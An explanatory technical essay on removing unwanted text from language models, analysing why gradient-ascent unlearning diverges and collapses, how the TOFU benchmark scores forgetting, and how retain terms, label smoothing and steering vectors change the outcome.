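# Training a model away from unwanted text: why gradient ascent collapses and what bounded losses change

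## Steering vectors, unlearning and training against a text

Suppression training makes a language model less likely to produce a given text. Developers use it when a trained model repeats something they want removed, such as a stranger's home address or a page of a copyrighted novel, and retraining the model without that text would cost too much. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to increase its original training loss on the unwanted text. This removes the text but often also destroys the model's ability to write anything else, so a good deal of research has gone into losses that remove the text without this damage.

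Take one small case. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and then trained language models on questions and answers about them. One of the authors is Carmen Montenegro. Ask a model with this training what kind of books she writes, and it should reply that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Suppose an engineer wants that reply gone but does not want to touch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. She can freeze the weights, add a short list of new numbers to the model's internal activations at one layer, and adjust the new numbers step by step until the reply becomes improbable. That list is a steering vector. (The vector is an illustration; Maini and colleagues changed the weights themselves.)

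### A loss with no floor

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that token $k$ with logit $z_k$ gets

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $|y|$ tokens,

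$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Ordinary training lowers $L$, which cannot fall below zero. $L$ would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of one.

Gradient ascent raises the cross-entropy $L$ on the unwanted completion. Optimisers minimise by convention, so in practice the engineer minimises $-L$, which is the average log-probability of the completion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the gradient-ascent loss in this form and point out that it has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability falls towards zero.

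Suppose a toy vocabulary has three words, with logits of 5 for "Historical", 3 for "Romance" and 2 for "Crime". The softmax gives "Historical" a probability of 0.84, with a log of about −0.2. Cutting its logit by ten lowers the probability to about one in 4,000, with a log of −8.3. Cutting it by another ten lowers the probability to about one in 90 million, with a log of −18.3. For most purposes the first cut is enough, yet the second improves the loss by more than the first did, and a third would improve it by ten again. Because the loss has no minimum, training keeps pushing the logit down, which is one cause of the collapse into gibberish that often follows.

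### Where the trained change sits

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process each token in turn. Each layer reads from a running vector of numbers and adds its own result back into it. This running vector is the residual stream, and it is the usual place to steer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, write the intervention as

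$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $w$ the learned vector, $b$ a small bias term and $\alpha$ a strength that the user can turn up or down.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes one way to train such a vector. The experimenters freeze the model and optimise only the added vector, minimising the mean negative log-probability of a correct final answer. They keep the vector with the lowest validation loss, then test whether the model gets more answers right when it generates new responses. Negating the loss makes the same procedure suppress an answer, but the selection rule is then unreliable. The negated loss has no lower bound, so its lowest value will tend to belong to the most extreme vector, whatever that vector does to the rest of the model's output.

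A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a somewhat larger change. Where the model multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds a scaled product of $x$ and two thin, trainable matrices, so the layer computes $xW + \alpha\, x w_1 w_2^{\top}$. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and Wu and colleagues use four. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-four adapter about 33,000. After training, $\alpha\, w_1 w_2^{\top}$ can be added to $W$ directly, so there is no sharp distinction between a learned intervention on a frozen model and an edit of its weights.

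Another way to train a suppressing vector is to use pairs of answers, one with the unwanted content and one without, and reward the model for preferring the clean one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that such objectives require more from the training data than plain language modelling, which needs only single completions. Gradient ascent also needs only single completions, which was a large part of its early appeal.

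### The early case for gradient ascent

Unlearning suppresses text by changing a model's weights, with the more ambitious aim of leaving the model as if it had never seen certain data. The texts to remove form the forget set, and the texts on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. In principle, the solution is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but almost nobody can afford that for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

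In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to remove specific token sequences from language models. They negated the training objective on 200-token passages that GPT-Neo, a family of open models, had partly memorised. They stopped the ascent when extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy had each fallen below its average on text the model had never seen. Extraction likelihood measures how much of a passage the model reproduces when prompted with its beginning, over many possible cut-off points. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top guess is the true next token.

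The results looked good for the bigger models. After forgetting 32 passages, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 percent on nine benchmarks, down from 52.3. The 125-million-parameter model's average fell from 43.4 to 39.9 percent, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every size, while forgetting the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost none. The stopping rule probably prevented much of the damage, because it ended each run long before the loss's lack of a lower bound could matter much.

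Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, then made the general argument for gradient ascent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to align a model with human preferences, needs good answers, which people often have to write. Gradient ascent needs only bad ones, which developers can gather from user reports or from testers who try to provoke the model. It takes about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, and Yao and colleagues put their method at 2 percent of RLHF's computing time. They answered critics who had called ascent too coarse by arguing that a large model has enough spare capacity to tolerate an operation that would wreck a small classifier. They also thought that developers with little money should stop harmful answers before working on helpful ones, since a single bad answer can lose a user's trust, which would make a string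 of blank spaces an acceptable reply to a harmful question.

The cost argument holds up. The data argument needs a qualification, because the same paper's full recipe also uses a second dataset of ordinary prompts, in the same format as the bad ones, and penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on them. The paper's own trial of plain ascent on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, weakens the tolerance argument, because after about 1,000 batches the model also answered harmless factual questions with nonsense. Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) object in *Second-Order Information Matters* that gradient ascent ignores the remaining data, which leaves no control over how much of it the model retains, and that the final model can vary a lot between random seeds.

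### Three checks for targeted suppression

Yao and colleagues require unlearning to work on the given samples, extend to similar ones and leave responses to normal prompts alone. Suppression is targeted only if it meets all three requirements. They also measure the fluency of the output.

The model has to stop producing the content in any wording. After a vector is trained against the exact sentence about Carmen Montenegro, the model might still produce "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", or reveal the fact when the question changes. This is a particular concern with steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that they often generalise well, but that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail.

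Unlearning must leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, which can be checked by comparing the model with the original on prompts outside the forget set. Behaviour on prompts similar to the forget set is the hardest to preserve. Maini and colleagues unlearned ten of the invented authors in their dataset, using gradient ascent together with a loss on retained data. The model's answers deteriorated sharply on the other invented authors and less on real ones, but its general knowledge hardly changed, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

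The output also has to be fluent. Yao and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to a separate reference model, and they add a diversity score, the share of distinct tokens. Perplexity alone is not enough, because a single character repeated for a whole paragraph is very predictable. Plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 47 percent to 1 percent, but diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.12, and most of the outputs were whitespace or meaningless strings.

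A model can easily pass some of these checks by accident. One that answers every question with blank space no longer talks about Carmen Montenegro. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything, an example from Zhang and colleagues, also no longer talks about her, and its English is good. A model that hasn't been trained since the complaint came in is still fluent, and all its answers are unchanged, including those that should have changed.

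### The TOFU benchmark

Forgetting is hard to measure on real people because nobody knows how often a real person appears in a web-scale training set, and so nobody knows what a model trained without that person would look like. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, or 4,000 pairs in all. When GPT-4 first generated the authors, it kept giving them birthdays around 1975 and books with "tides" and "shadows" in the title, so Maini and colleagues specified birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance.

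The TOFU test begins by fine-tuning a model on all 4,000 pairs. The unlearning method must then remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20), who form the forget set. The remaining authors form the retain set. For comparison, Maini and colleagues train a retain model, which is not trained on the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU has two headline scores.

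Forget quality starts from a truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and five wrong answers in a similar form (Carmen Montenegro writes romance, for example). The ratio divides the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the paraphrase, each adjusted for length:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

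A model that knows the fact gives a low ratio. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence, and a method could lower that probability while leaving the fact easy to elicit. Maini and colleagues compute $R$ on every forget question for the unlearned model and the retain model, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means that the test detects a significant difference between the two models. The p-value also drops if training makes the true answer far less likely than it is under a model that never saw it, because the ratio then overshoots.

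Model utility covers everything else. It combines three measures: the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between that answer and what the model writes, and a rescaled truth ratio. Each is computed on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single low number reduces it sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 and a harmonic mean of 0.31. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) adds a stricter test of retention, using 400 questions from outside the forget set that play no part in the unlearning, since in practice nobody can train on everything a model should keep.

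Neither score measures whether the model still writes sensible prose when asked about a forgotten author. Utility excludes the forget set, and forget quality only compares the probabilities of answers that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. A method could therefore score well on both and still answer the question about Carmen Montenegro with a row of blank spaces. The truth ratio also uses reworded answers but keeps the original question.

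Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent and three other simple methods on two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. When the models had to forget 1 percent of the authors, none of the methods reached a p-value of 0.05, even after ten passes over the data. On the larger forget sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but by then the models were unusable. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) ran the same task with LoRA adapters, and the variants that used gradient ascent again lost much of their model utility.

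## Why gradient ascent keeps pushing until the output is gibberish

Gradient ascent ruins a model because its push on an unwanted token grows as the token becomes less likely, then levels off at its maximum and stays there for as long as training runs. A short calculation with the softmax shows this and suggests why the ruined model so often repeats a single token.

### What one training step does to the logits

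Call the unwanted token $u$. Its log-probability is its own logit minus a normalising term that all the logits share:

$$\log p_u = z_u - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term contributes 1 to the derivative with respect to $z_u$ and nothing to the other derivatives. The second contributes minus the token's own probability, for every token in the vocabulary. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial \log p_u}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_u & \text{if } v = u,\\ -p_v & \text{if } v \neq u. \end{cases}$$

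Gradient ascent minimises $\log p_u$, so each step moves every logit against its derivative. The unwanted token's logit falls in proportion to $1-p_u$, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's probability. In the toy vocabulary of three genres, the unwanted token "Historical" has a probability of 0.84, "Romance" 0.11 and "Crime" 0.04. The first step therefore lowers the logit of "Historical" in proportion to 0.16 and raises those of "Romance" and "Crime" in proportion to 0.11 and 0.04.

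Gradient ascent pushes harder as it succeeds, because $1-p_u$ approaches 1 as $p_u$ falls. The push is 0.99 when the probability is one in a hundred and 0.999999999 when it is one in a billion. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_u$, which has the same derivatives with the signs reversed. It raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p_u$, so its push shrinks to zero as the probability approaches one.

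The same formula makes gradient ascent slow to start. If a model has memorised a token and gives it a probability of 0.999, the first push on that token has a strength of only 0.001.

### One logit, followed for a long time

A model with a single adjustable number makes the difference concrete. Hold the competitors fixed, with a combined score of zero, so that the unwanted token's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let training proceed by gradient flow, an idealisation in which the steps are infinitely small and time replaces the step count, at a rate of one. Then

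$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(1-p) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z + e^{z} = z_0 + e^{z_0} - t.$$

If $p$ starts at 0.9, a logit of 2.2, the right-hand side is $11.2 - t$. Once $z$ is well below zero, $e^z$ is negligible, so the logit is approximately $11.2 - t$. The table compares this with ordinary training from the same starting point.

| Time | Logit, gradient ascent | Probability | Logit, ordinary training | Probability |
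|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 20 | −8.8 | 0.00015 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| 50 | −38.8 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | −88.8 | about 10⁻³⁹ | 4.7 | 0.99 |

Gradient ascent lowers the token's probability below one percent by about time 16, which would be low enough for most people who want the token removed. The remaining 84 units of training time lower the logit by another 84, whereas ordinary training changes the logit by 2.5 over the whole run.

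Gradient ascent therefore has to be stopped early, but the right moment is hard to find. Suppose a model that had never seen Carmen Montenegro's biography would still give "Historical" a probability of 0.1, because many novelists write historical fiction. Gradient ascent brings the probability down to 0.1 at time 13.3. The probability stays between 0.05 and 0.15 for only 1.3 units of time, then falls too low.

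The right moment to stop also differs from token to token. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches 0.1 at time 3. One that starts at 0.99 takes until time 106, by which time the token that started at 0.9 has a logit of about −94. No single stopping time suits a forget set whose tokens start at such different probabilities. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* similarly criticises gradient ascent for applying the same updates to every sequence in the forget set, although each needs a different number. Real training runs mostly use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the times in this example do not translate into step counts.

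### The proof of linear divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove that the same steady drift occurs in logistic regression. This model takes the dot product of an input vector $x$ and a weight vector $\theta$, and turns the result into a probability with the same function as above. They run gradient descent on the gradient-ascent loss over $n$ labelled examples, with step size $\eta$. They assume that the inputs are linearly independent, with no more examples than dimensions, and that the inputs and the starting weights are bounded in size. They also assume that the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, meaning that the dot product of any two is at most a constant divided by $n$. After $t$ steps the weights satisfy

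$$\frac{C_1\,\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \|\theta^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X} \;\le\; \frac{C_2\,\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants that do not depend on $t$. The quantity in the middle is the combined distance that the logits of the $n$ forget examples have moved. It lies between two straight lines, so the drift never levels off.

The proof follows the one-logit example closely. Each step moves an example's logit in proportion to $1-p$, plus interference from the other examples. Near-orthogonality keeps that interference to at most half of the example's own contribution. Because the starting weights and inputs are bounded, $1-p$ starts above a fixed minimum, and it only grows as $p$ falls. Every step therefore moves every logit by at least a fixed amount in the same direction.

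Zhang and colleagues regard some divergence as probably unavoidable, since unlearning tries to undo an optimisation, and they object mainly to its speed. (The other half of their theorem gives a logarithmic drift for their own bounded loss, negative preference optimization or NPO.)

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so whatever "Historical" loses, other words must gain. The gradient formula determines who gains most if every logit is free to move. Each competitor rises in proportion to its own probability, so the gap between two competitors $s$ and $i$ changes at the rate

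$$\frac{d(z_s - z_i)}{dt} = p_s - p_i.$$

As the leading competitor pulls further ahead, its probability rises, and the next update pushes it up more strongly. In the toy vocabulary, "Romance" starts 2.7 times as probable as "Crime". By the time the logit of "Historical" has fallen by ten, "Romance" is about 24,000 times as probable as "Crime".

Gradient ascent pushes each competing token up in proportion to its probability. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a millionth of a unit of push, so nearly all of the push goes to the few competitors that are already most likely. This suggests a narrower problem than the one described in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, which calls the upward push "gradient spread" and says that in a large vocabulary it wastes effort on boosting all the other tokens.

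Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, reach a different conclusion. They argue that gradient ascent mainly lowers the unwanted token's logit and leaves the distances between the other logits alone, so the ratios between competitors stay the same. The runner-up $s$ then ends up with

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_u}.$$

The next most likely word may often be a synonym, in which case the model loses the original word but can still express the fact by rewording it.

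The two accounts give different numbers for the same starting point:

| Probability of "Historical" | "Romance" / "Crime", only the unwanted logit moves | "Romance" / "Crime", all logits move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (start) | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.08 |
| near 0 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Each calculation is correct under its own assumption. Zhai and colleagues explicitly assume that the update shifts the normalising term uniformly. This would hold exactly if an intervention adjusted only one token's score, as in the one-logit example. Their description of gradient descent as primarily lowering the unwanted logit is harder to accept in general. Even on the first step of the toy example, "Romance" rises almost three-quarters as fast as "Historical" falls, and the two speeds become equal as "Romance" takes over. The second calculation assumes that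 training can adjust each logit independently. This isn't true of a real network either, because a few thousand activations determine the scores of tens of thousands of tokens.

One way to test these two possibilities is to measure entropy, which is how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the toy example, it rises slightly, from 0.52 to 0.58, if the ratios stay fixed, and falls towards zero if the leading token takes all the probability.

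Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology, then measured the entropy of the first token of each answer to multiple-choice questions on the subject. Models unlearned with gradient ascent had extremely low entropy, and their logits were concentrated on a few tokens with very large values. That result favours the second account.

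Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, E, that read "I don't know". Models unlearned with methods from the gradient-ascent family chose it very often, and they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell to about 20 percent, as expected from random guessing. The models had learned to prefer the last option regardless of its text.

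NPO belongs to this family too, and Gu and colleagues found the same low entropy there. NPO multiplies each example's gradient by a weight, which slows the movement but does not change how the competing tokens share the gains.

The leader-takes-all account suggests one way gradient ascent could produce repeated tokens. Some tokens, such as a space or "the", are plausible after many prefixes. Gradient ascent raises the probability of such a token after each one, and because the same weights serve every prefix, these increases can add up. If the token becomes the most likely one after every prefix, including those that end in the token itself, the model will repeat it without end. The whitespace that Yao and colleagues got from OPT-1.3B would fit this explanation.

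The simple account predicts that the model will favour a plausible rival such as "Romance", but Gu and colleagues found that the favoured tokens were often rare or unrelated to the question. The structure of the output layer may explain the difference. A token's logit is the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector. Moving the activation away from the vector for "Historical" also lowers the logits of words with similar vectors, and it raises the logit of any token whose vector points the other way, whether or not that token makes sense in the sentence.

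### How the damage reaches other text

In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the weights change only along the directions of the forget inputs, so ascent harms other text only when its inputs overlap with those directions. An input orthogonal to all of them would keep its prediction exactly, however long the ascent ran. The theorem therefore shows that the weights drift, but not that the model collapses.

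Even a small overlap between prompts is enough for gradient ascent to damage unrelated answers. Suppose the logit of the token that starts at 0.9 is the dot product of a weight vector and an input of length one. A second prompt, on an unrelated subject, also has an input of length one, and the dot product of the two inputs is 0.05. Every unit by which the first logit falls then lowers the second by 0.05. If the second prompt's correct answer also starts at 0.9, it falls only to 0.86 by the time the unwanted token reaches 0.01, but by time 100 it is at 0.09. The overlap was the same throughout, so the extra damage came entirely from training after the unwanted token had reached 0.01.

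A language model uses the same weights to produce every token in every context, so training it away from one text also affects others. The damage is greater because gradient ascent pushes against every token in the unwanted answer, and most of those tokens aren't sensitive. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, the model learns to avoid "writes in the genre of" along with "Historical Fiction". Zhai and colleagues found that, on average, only 25 to 28 percent of the tokens in TOFU's forget sets belonged to the sensitive information. The rest were common words that the model needs everywhere else.

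Some TOFU answers contain no facts to forget. For example, one question asks which authors influenced Moshe Ben-David, another of the invented writers, and the model should reply that no definitive information is available. Gradient ascent on that answer trains the model away from an ordinary, honest response to a question it can't answer. Zhai and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks separate such cases from those where the model has to forget facts.

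### Gradient ascent on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over each TOFU forget set, using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and averaging over five random seeds. When the task was to forget 5 percent of the authors, model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved very briefly and then fell too, as one would expect if the probabilities of the true answers fell into the right range and then kept falling.

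Zhang and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved from the initial model's. On questions about the real world, unrelated to the forgotten authors, the divergence grew rapidly and the model's answers turned into gibberish. In the 10 percent task, the divergence on the forget set exploded too. They conclude that a large divergence on the forget set is not a sign of good unlearning, although some earlier methods had tried to maximise it.

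The best stopping point varied with the task and, according to Zhang and colleagues, followed no discernible pattern. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then collapsed. The whole run lasted only a dozen or so steps (ten passes over 40 questions, at 32 questions per step), so the peak came about halfway through. In the 5 and 10 percent tasks, forget quality rose to a maximum and then shrank to an exponentially small value. That maximum was below 0.05, TOFU's threshold for successful unlearning, so no stopping point would have met it.

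This is a serious practical objection. Engineers can find the peak on TOFU because the benchmark supplies a model that was never trained on the forget set. Outside a benchmark they don't have that model, and if they did, they could use it instead of unlearning.

### Adding a retain term

The obvious remedy is to combine the ascent with ordinary training on text the model should keep. This variant often goes by the name of gradient difference. It minimises

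$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log p] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[-\log p],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The retain term cannot fall below zero, but the first term still has no lower bound, so neither does the sum.

If the second prompt in the overlap example is added to the retain set, with $\lambda = 1$, the probability of its correct answer no longer falls to 0.09. It rises and settles near 0.95, where the upward push of ordinary training balances the small downward push from the ascent. The unwanted logit still falls almost exactly as fast as before. But for a third prompt that overlaps with the first by 0.05, does not overlap with the second, and is not in the retain set, the probability of the correct answer still falls to 0.09. The retain term therefore protects the text in the retain set and any text that shares features with it, while the ascent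 continues to damage the rest.

Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent overpowered the retain term even in a very small model. They used a classifier with 128 trainable weights on a synthetic task with 200 points to forget and 1,000 to keep. The learning rates for gradient ascent had to be small enough to keep training stable for 2,000 steps. Both with and without a retain term, gradient ascent came close to the ideal retrained model on the forget points within 1,200 steps, but its predictions on the points to keep diverged as training continued. In the 1 percent TOFU task, the version with a retain term peaked at the sixth step and then declined, as plain gradient ascent did.

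In Zhai and colleagues' results on the 5 percent task, a retain term helped on one model and failed on another. They scored fluency with a classifier that detects gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. Exact memorisation measures how much of the original answers the model still reproduces.

| Model | Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Fluency | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
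| Llama-2-7B | Before unlearning | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| | Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| | Gradient ascent and retain term | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| | Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before unlearning | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| | Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| | Gradient ascent and retain term | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
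| | Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination passed the forget-quality threshold, and the model lost some utility but stayed fluent. On Llama-2-7B, the combination narrowly missed the threshold, and most of the model's answers about the forgotten authors were probably gibberish.

Zhai and colleagues describe both methods as collapsing catastrophically, but in the rows for plain gradient ascent, the model has forgotten almost nothing and so has lost little utility. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' runs, since Zhai and colleagues tried learning rates at least as high and used the same number of passes. The choice of which settings to report may explain the difference. A respectable utility score for gradient ascent means little unless the model also forgot the unwanted text in the same run.

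*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that removes the first Harry Potter book from OPT-2.7B. Plain gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 15.6 to $1.1 \times 10^{71}$. The paper takes its baseline figures from an earlier one.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so that number means tokens in a Wikipedia article had an average log-probability of about −164. A model guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would average about −11. Only logits that have drifted by hundreds of units can produce a result so much worse than guessing, and here they did so on text outside the forget set.

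Adding a retain term prevented the collapse and kept perplexity at 16.2, but forgetting was poor. One measure compares a model's output with that of a model never trained on the book, and lower scores are better. The unlearned model scored 2.34, worse than the untouched model's 1.53.

In the other task, MUSE-News, a model must forget a set of BBC articles and keep its knowledge of others. Llama-2-7B scored 55.2 on the articles to keep before unlearning. Plain gradient ascent reduced this to 0, and with a retain term the score was still only 6.7. The retain term thus preserves general fluency better than knowledge close to the forget set, which agrees with what Maini and colleagues found for TOFU's other invented authors.

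### Label-smoothed gradient ascent

Pang and colleagues try to fix gradient ascent by combining it with a generalised form of label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing trains a classifier on slightly softened labels. With three classes and a smoothing rate $r$ of 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their version also allows negative rates, which sharpen the label, so $r = -0.3$ gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

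They carry this over to unlearning by treating whole texts as the classes. For each text to forget, they collect $K-1$ "normal" texts. On TOFU these are the most similar entries in the retain set, or a safe reply such as "I don't know" where nothing is similar enough. On the other benchmarks GPT-4o-mini writes them. Plain gradient ascent corresponds to the label (−1, 0, 0, …), where a negative number means forgetting and a positive one means learning. The smoothed label is

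$$\left(-\left(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{K}\,r\right),\; -\tfrac{r}{K},\; -\tfrac{r}{K},\;\dots\right).$$

Taken literally, a positive rate $r$ weakens the ascent on the forget text and also applies a little ascent to the normal texts. A negative rate strengthens the ascent on the forget text and trains the model normally on the others. With $K = 4$ and $r = -2$, the forget text gets a weight of −2.5 and each normal text gets +0.5. Most of the settings that worked best were negative, so the successful version is close to gradient ascent with a retain term whose examples resemble the text to be forgotten.

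Pang and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically: the gradients from the normal texts turn each update away from the direction of pure ascent. They also derive an optimal smoothing rate, which makes the combined update as short as possible. But minimizing the update's length doesn't guarantee that it lowers the unwanted text's probability, and the best rate changes as training proceeds. In practice, they try several fixed rates and use the formula only to predict whether the best one should be positive or negative, which largely agrees with their results.

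Matched examples helped in some cases. On the 1 percent TOFU task with OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 under plain gradient ascent to 0.40 at a rate of −4, while utility fell from 0.485 to 0.475. On Phi-1.5, forget quality rose from 0.05 to 0.10. On Llama-2-7B, when the normal texts came from the retain set, no rate improved on gradient ascent's 0.007. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts instead, Llama-2-7B reached 0.27, but Phi-1.5 did worse than under plain ascent. The best rate also changed with the source of the texts, so a developer would have to search for it again for each model and dataset, using a score that depends on a retrained model.

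The method did not remove the divergence. On the Harry Potter task, OPT-2.7B's perplexity was $6.3 \times 10^{72}$ at a rate of −0.2, slightly worse than with plain ascent. It fell to about 1.3 million at −0.8 and 671,000 at −2, but both are still more than ten times the roughly 50,000 that a model guessing uniformly would score. Llama-2-7B fared better, with a perplexity of 47 after plain ascent and 11.5 at a rate of −0.4, compared with 9.0 before unlearning.

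Pang and colleagues report that their method meets every criterion on MUSE-News, including the one for retained knowledge, which requires only a score above zero. The model started at 55.2 on that measure and fell to 1.95 with their method. Plain gradient ascent with an ordinary retain term scored 6.7.

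## How a steering vector or adapter collapses

A steering vector adds the same numbers to a model's activations on every prompt. Gradient ascent can easily make the vector strong but can do little to make it selective. If the vector grows large enough, the prompt no longer affects the output. An adapter is more flexible because what it adds depends on its input, but models with adapters trained by gradient ascent have still tended either to keep the unwanted text or to lose much of their general ability.

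### A vector just before the output layer

The simplest case to work out is a vector $v$ added to the final activation $h$, leaving aside the normalization that real models apply at that point. The output layer stores one row of weights for each token, called its unembedding row. If $r_k$ is the row for token $k$, the logit is $z_k = r_k \cdot (h+v)$. The chain rule and the logit gradient from the previous section then give

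$$\frac{\partial \log p_u}{\partial v} = r_u - \sum_k p_k\, r_k.$$

This is the unwanted token's row minus the average row, weighted by token probability. Gradient ascent moves $v$ the opposite way. In the toy vocabulary, "Historical" starts with a probability of 0.84, so the average row is close to the row for "Historical" and the two terms nearly cancel. Once its probability is close to zero and "Romance" has nearly all the probability, the gradient settles at the row for "Historical" minus the row for "Romance". That difference is fixed, so $v$ grows at a constant speed in one direction and the loss falls without limit.

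When a reply has several tokens, the gradient is an average over their positions, so the vector also moves away from the rows for "writes", "in" and "genre".

### The same shift on every prompt

Adding $v$ changes the logit of token $k$ by $r_k \cdot v$, whatever the prompt $x$ is. The new probabilities are

$$p_v(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\, e^{r_k \cdot v}}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\, e^{r_j \cdot v}}.$$

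Suppose $v$ lowers the logit of "Historical" by ten and leaves the others alone. As in the first example, that is enough to suppress the word after the question about Carmen Montenegro. But suppose another user asks who looks after a town's archives, and without $v$ the model would give "Historical" a probability of 0.95, as the first word of "Historical Society". Adding $v$ lowers that probability to less than 0.001.

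In the earlier example, two prompts had an overlap of 0.05, and the damage to the second prompt built up slowly. A vector at the last layer behaves like a weight on an input that equals one for every prompt, so any two prompts overlap completely.

By the same formula, the token most aligned with $v$ takes over as $v$ grows, even if it was originally unlikely. The effect of a token's original probability is fixed, while the effect of its alignment grows in proportion to the length of $v$. Suppose each unit of length raises the logit of "Romance" by 1 and that of a rare token by 1.5. If "Romance" starts with a probability of 0.11 and the rare token with one in a million, the rare token becomes the more likely of the two after about 23 units.

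Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a general version of this for an idealised model with no normalization that has learned its training data perfectly. As the steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, until only the tokens the vector favours most are left. That fits the rare and unrelated tokens Gu and colleagues found in unlearned models, although those models had changed weights rather than a steering vector.

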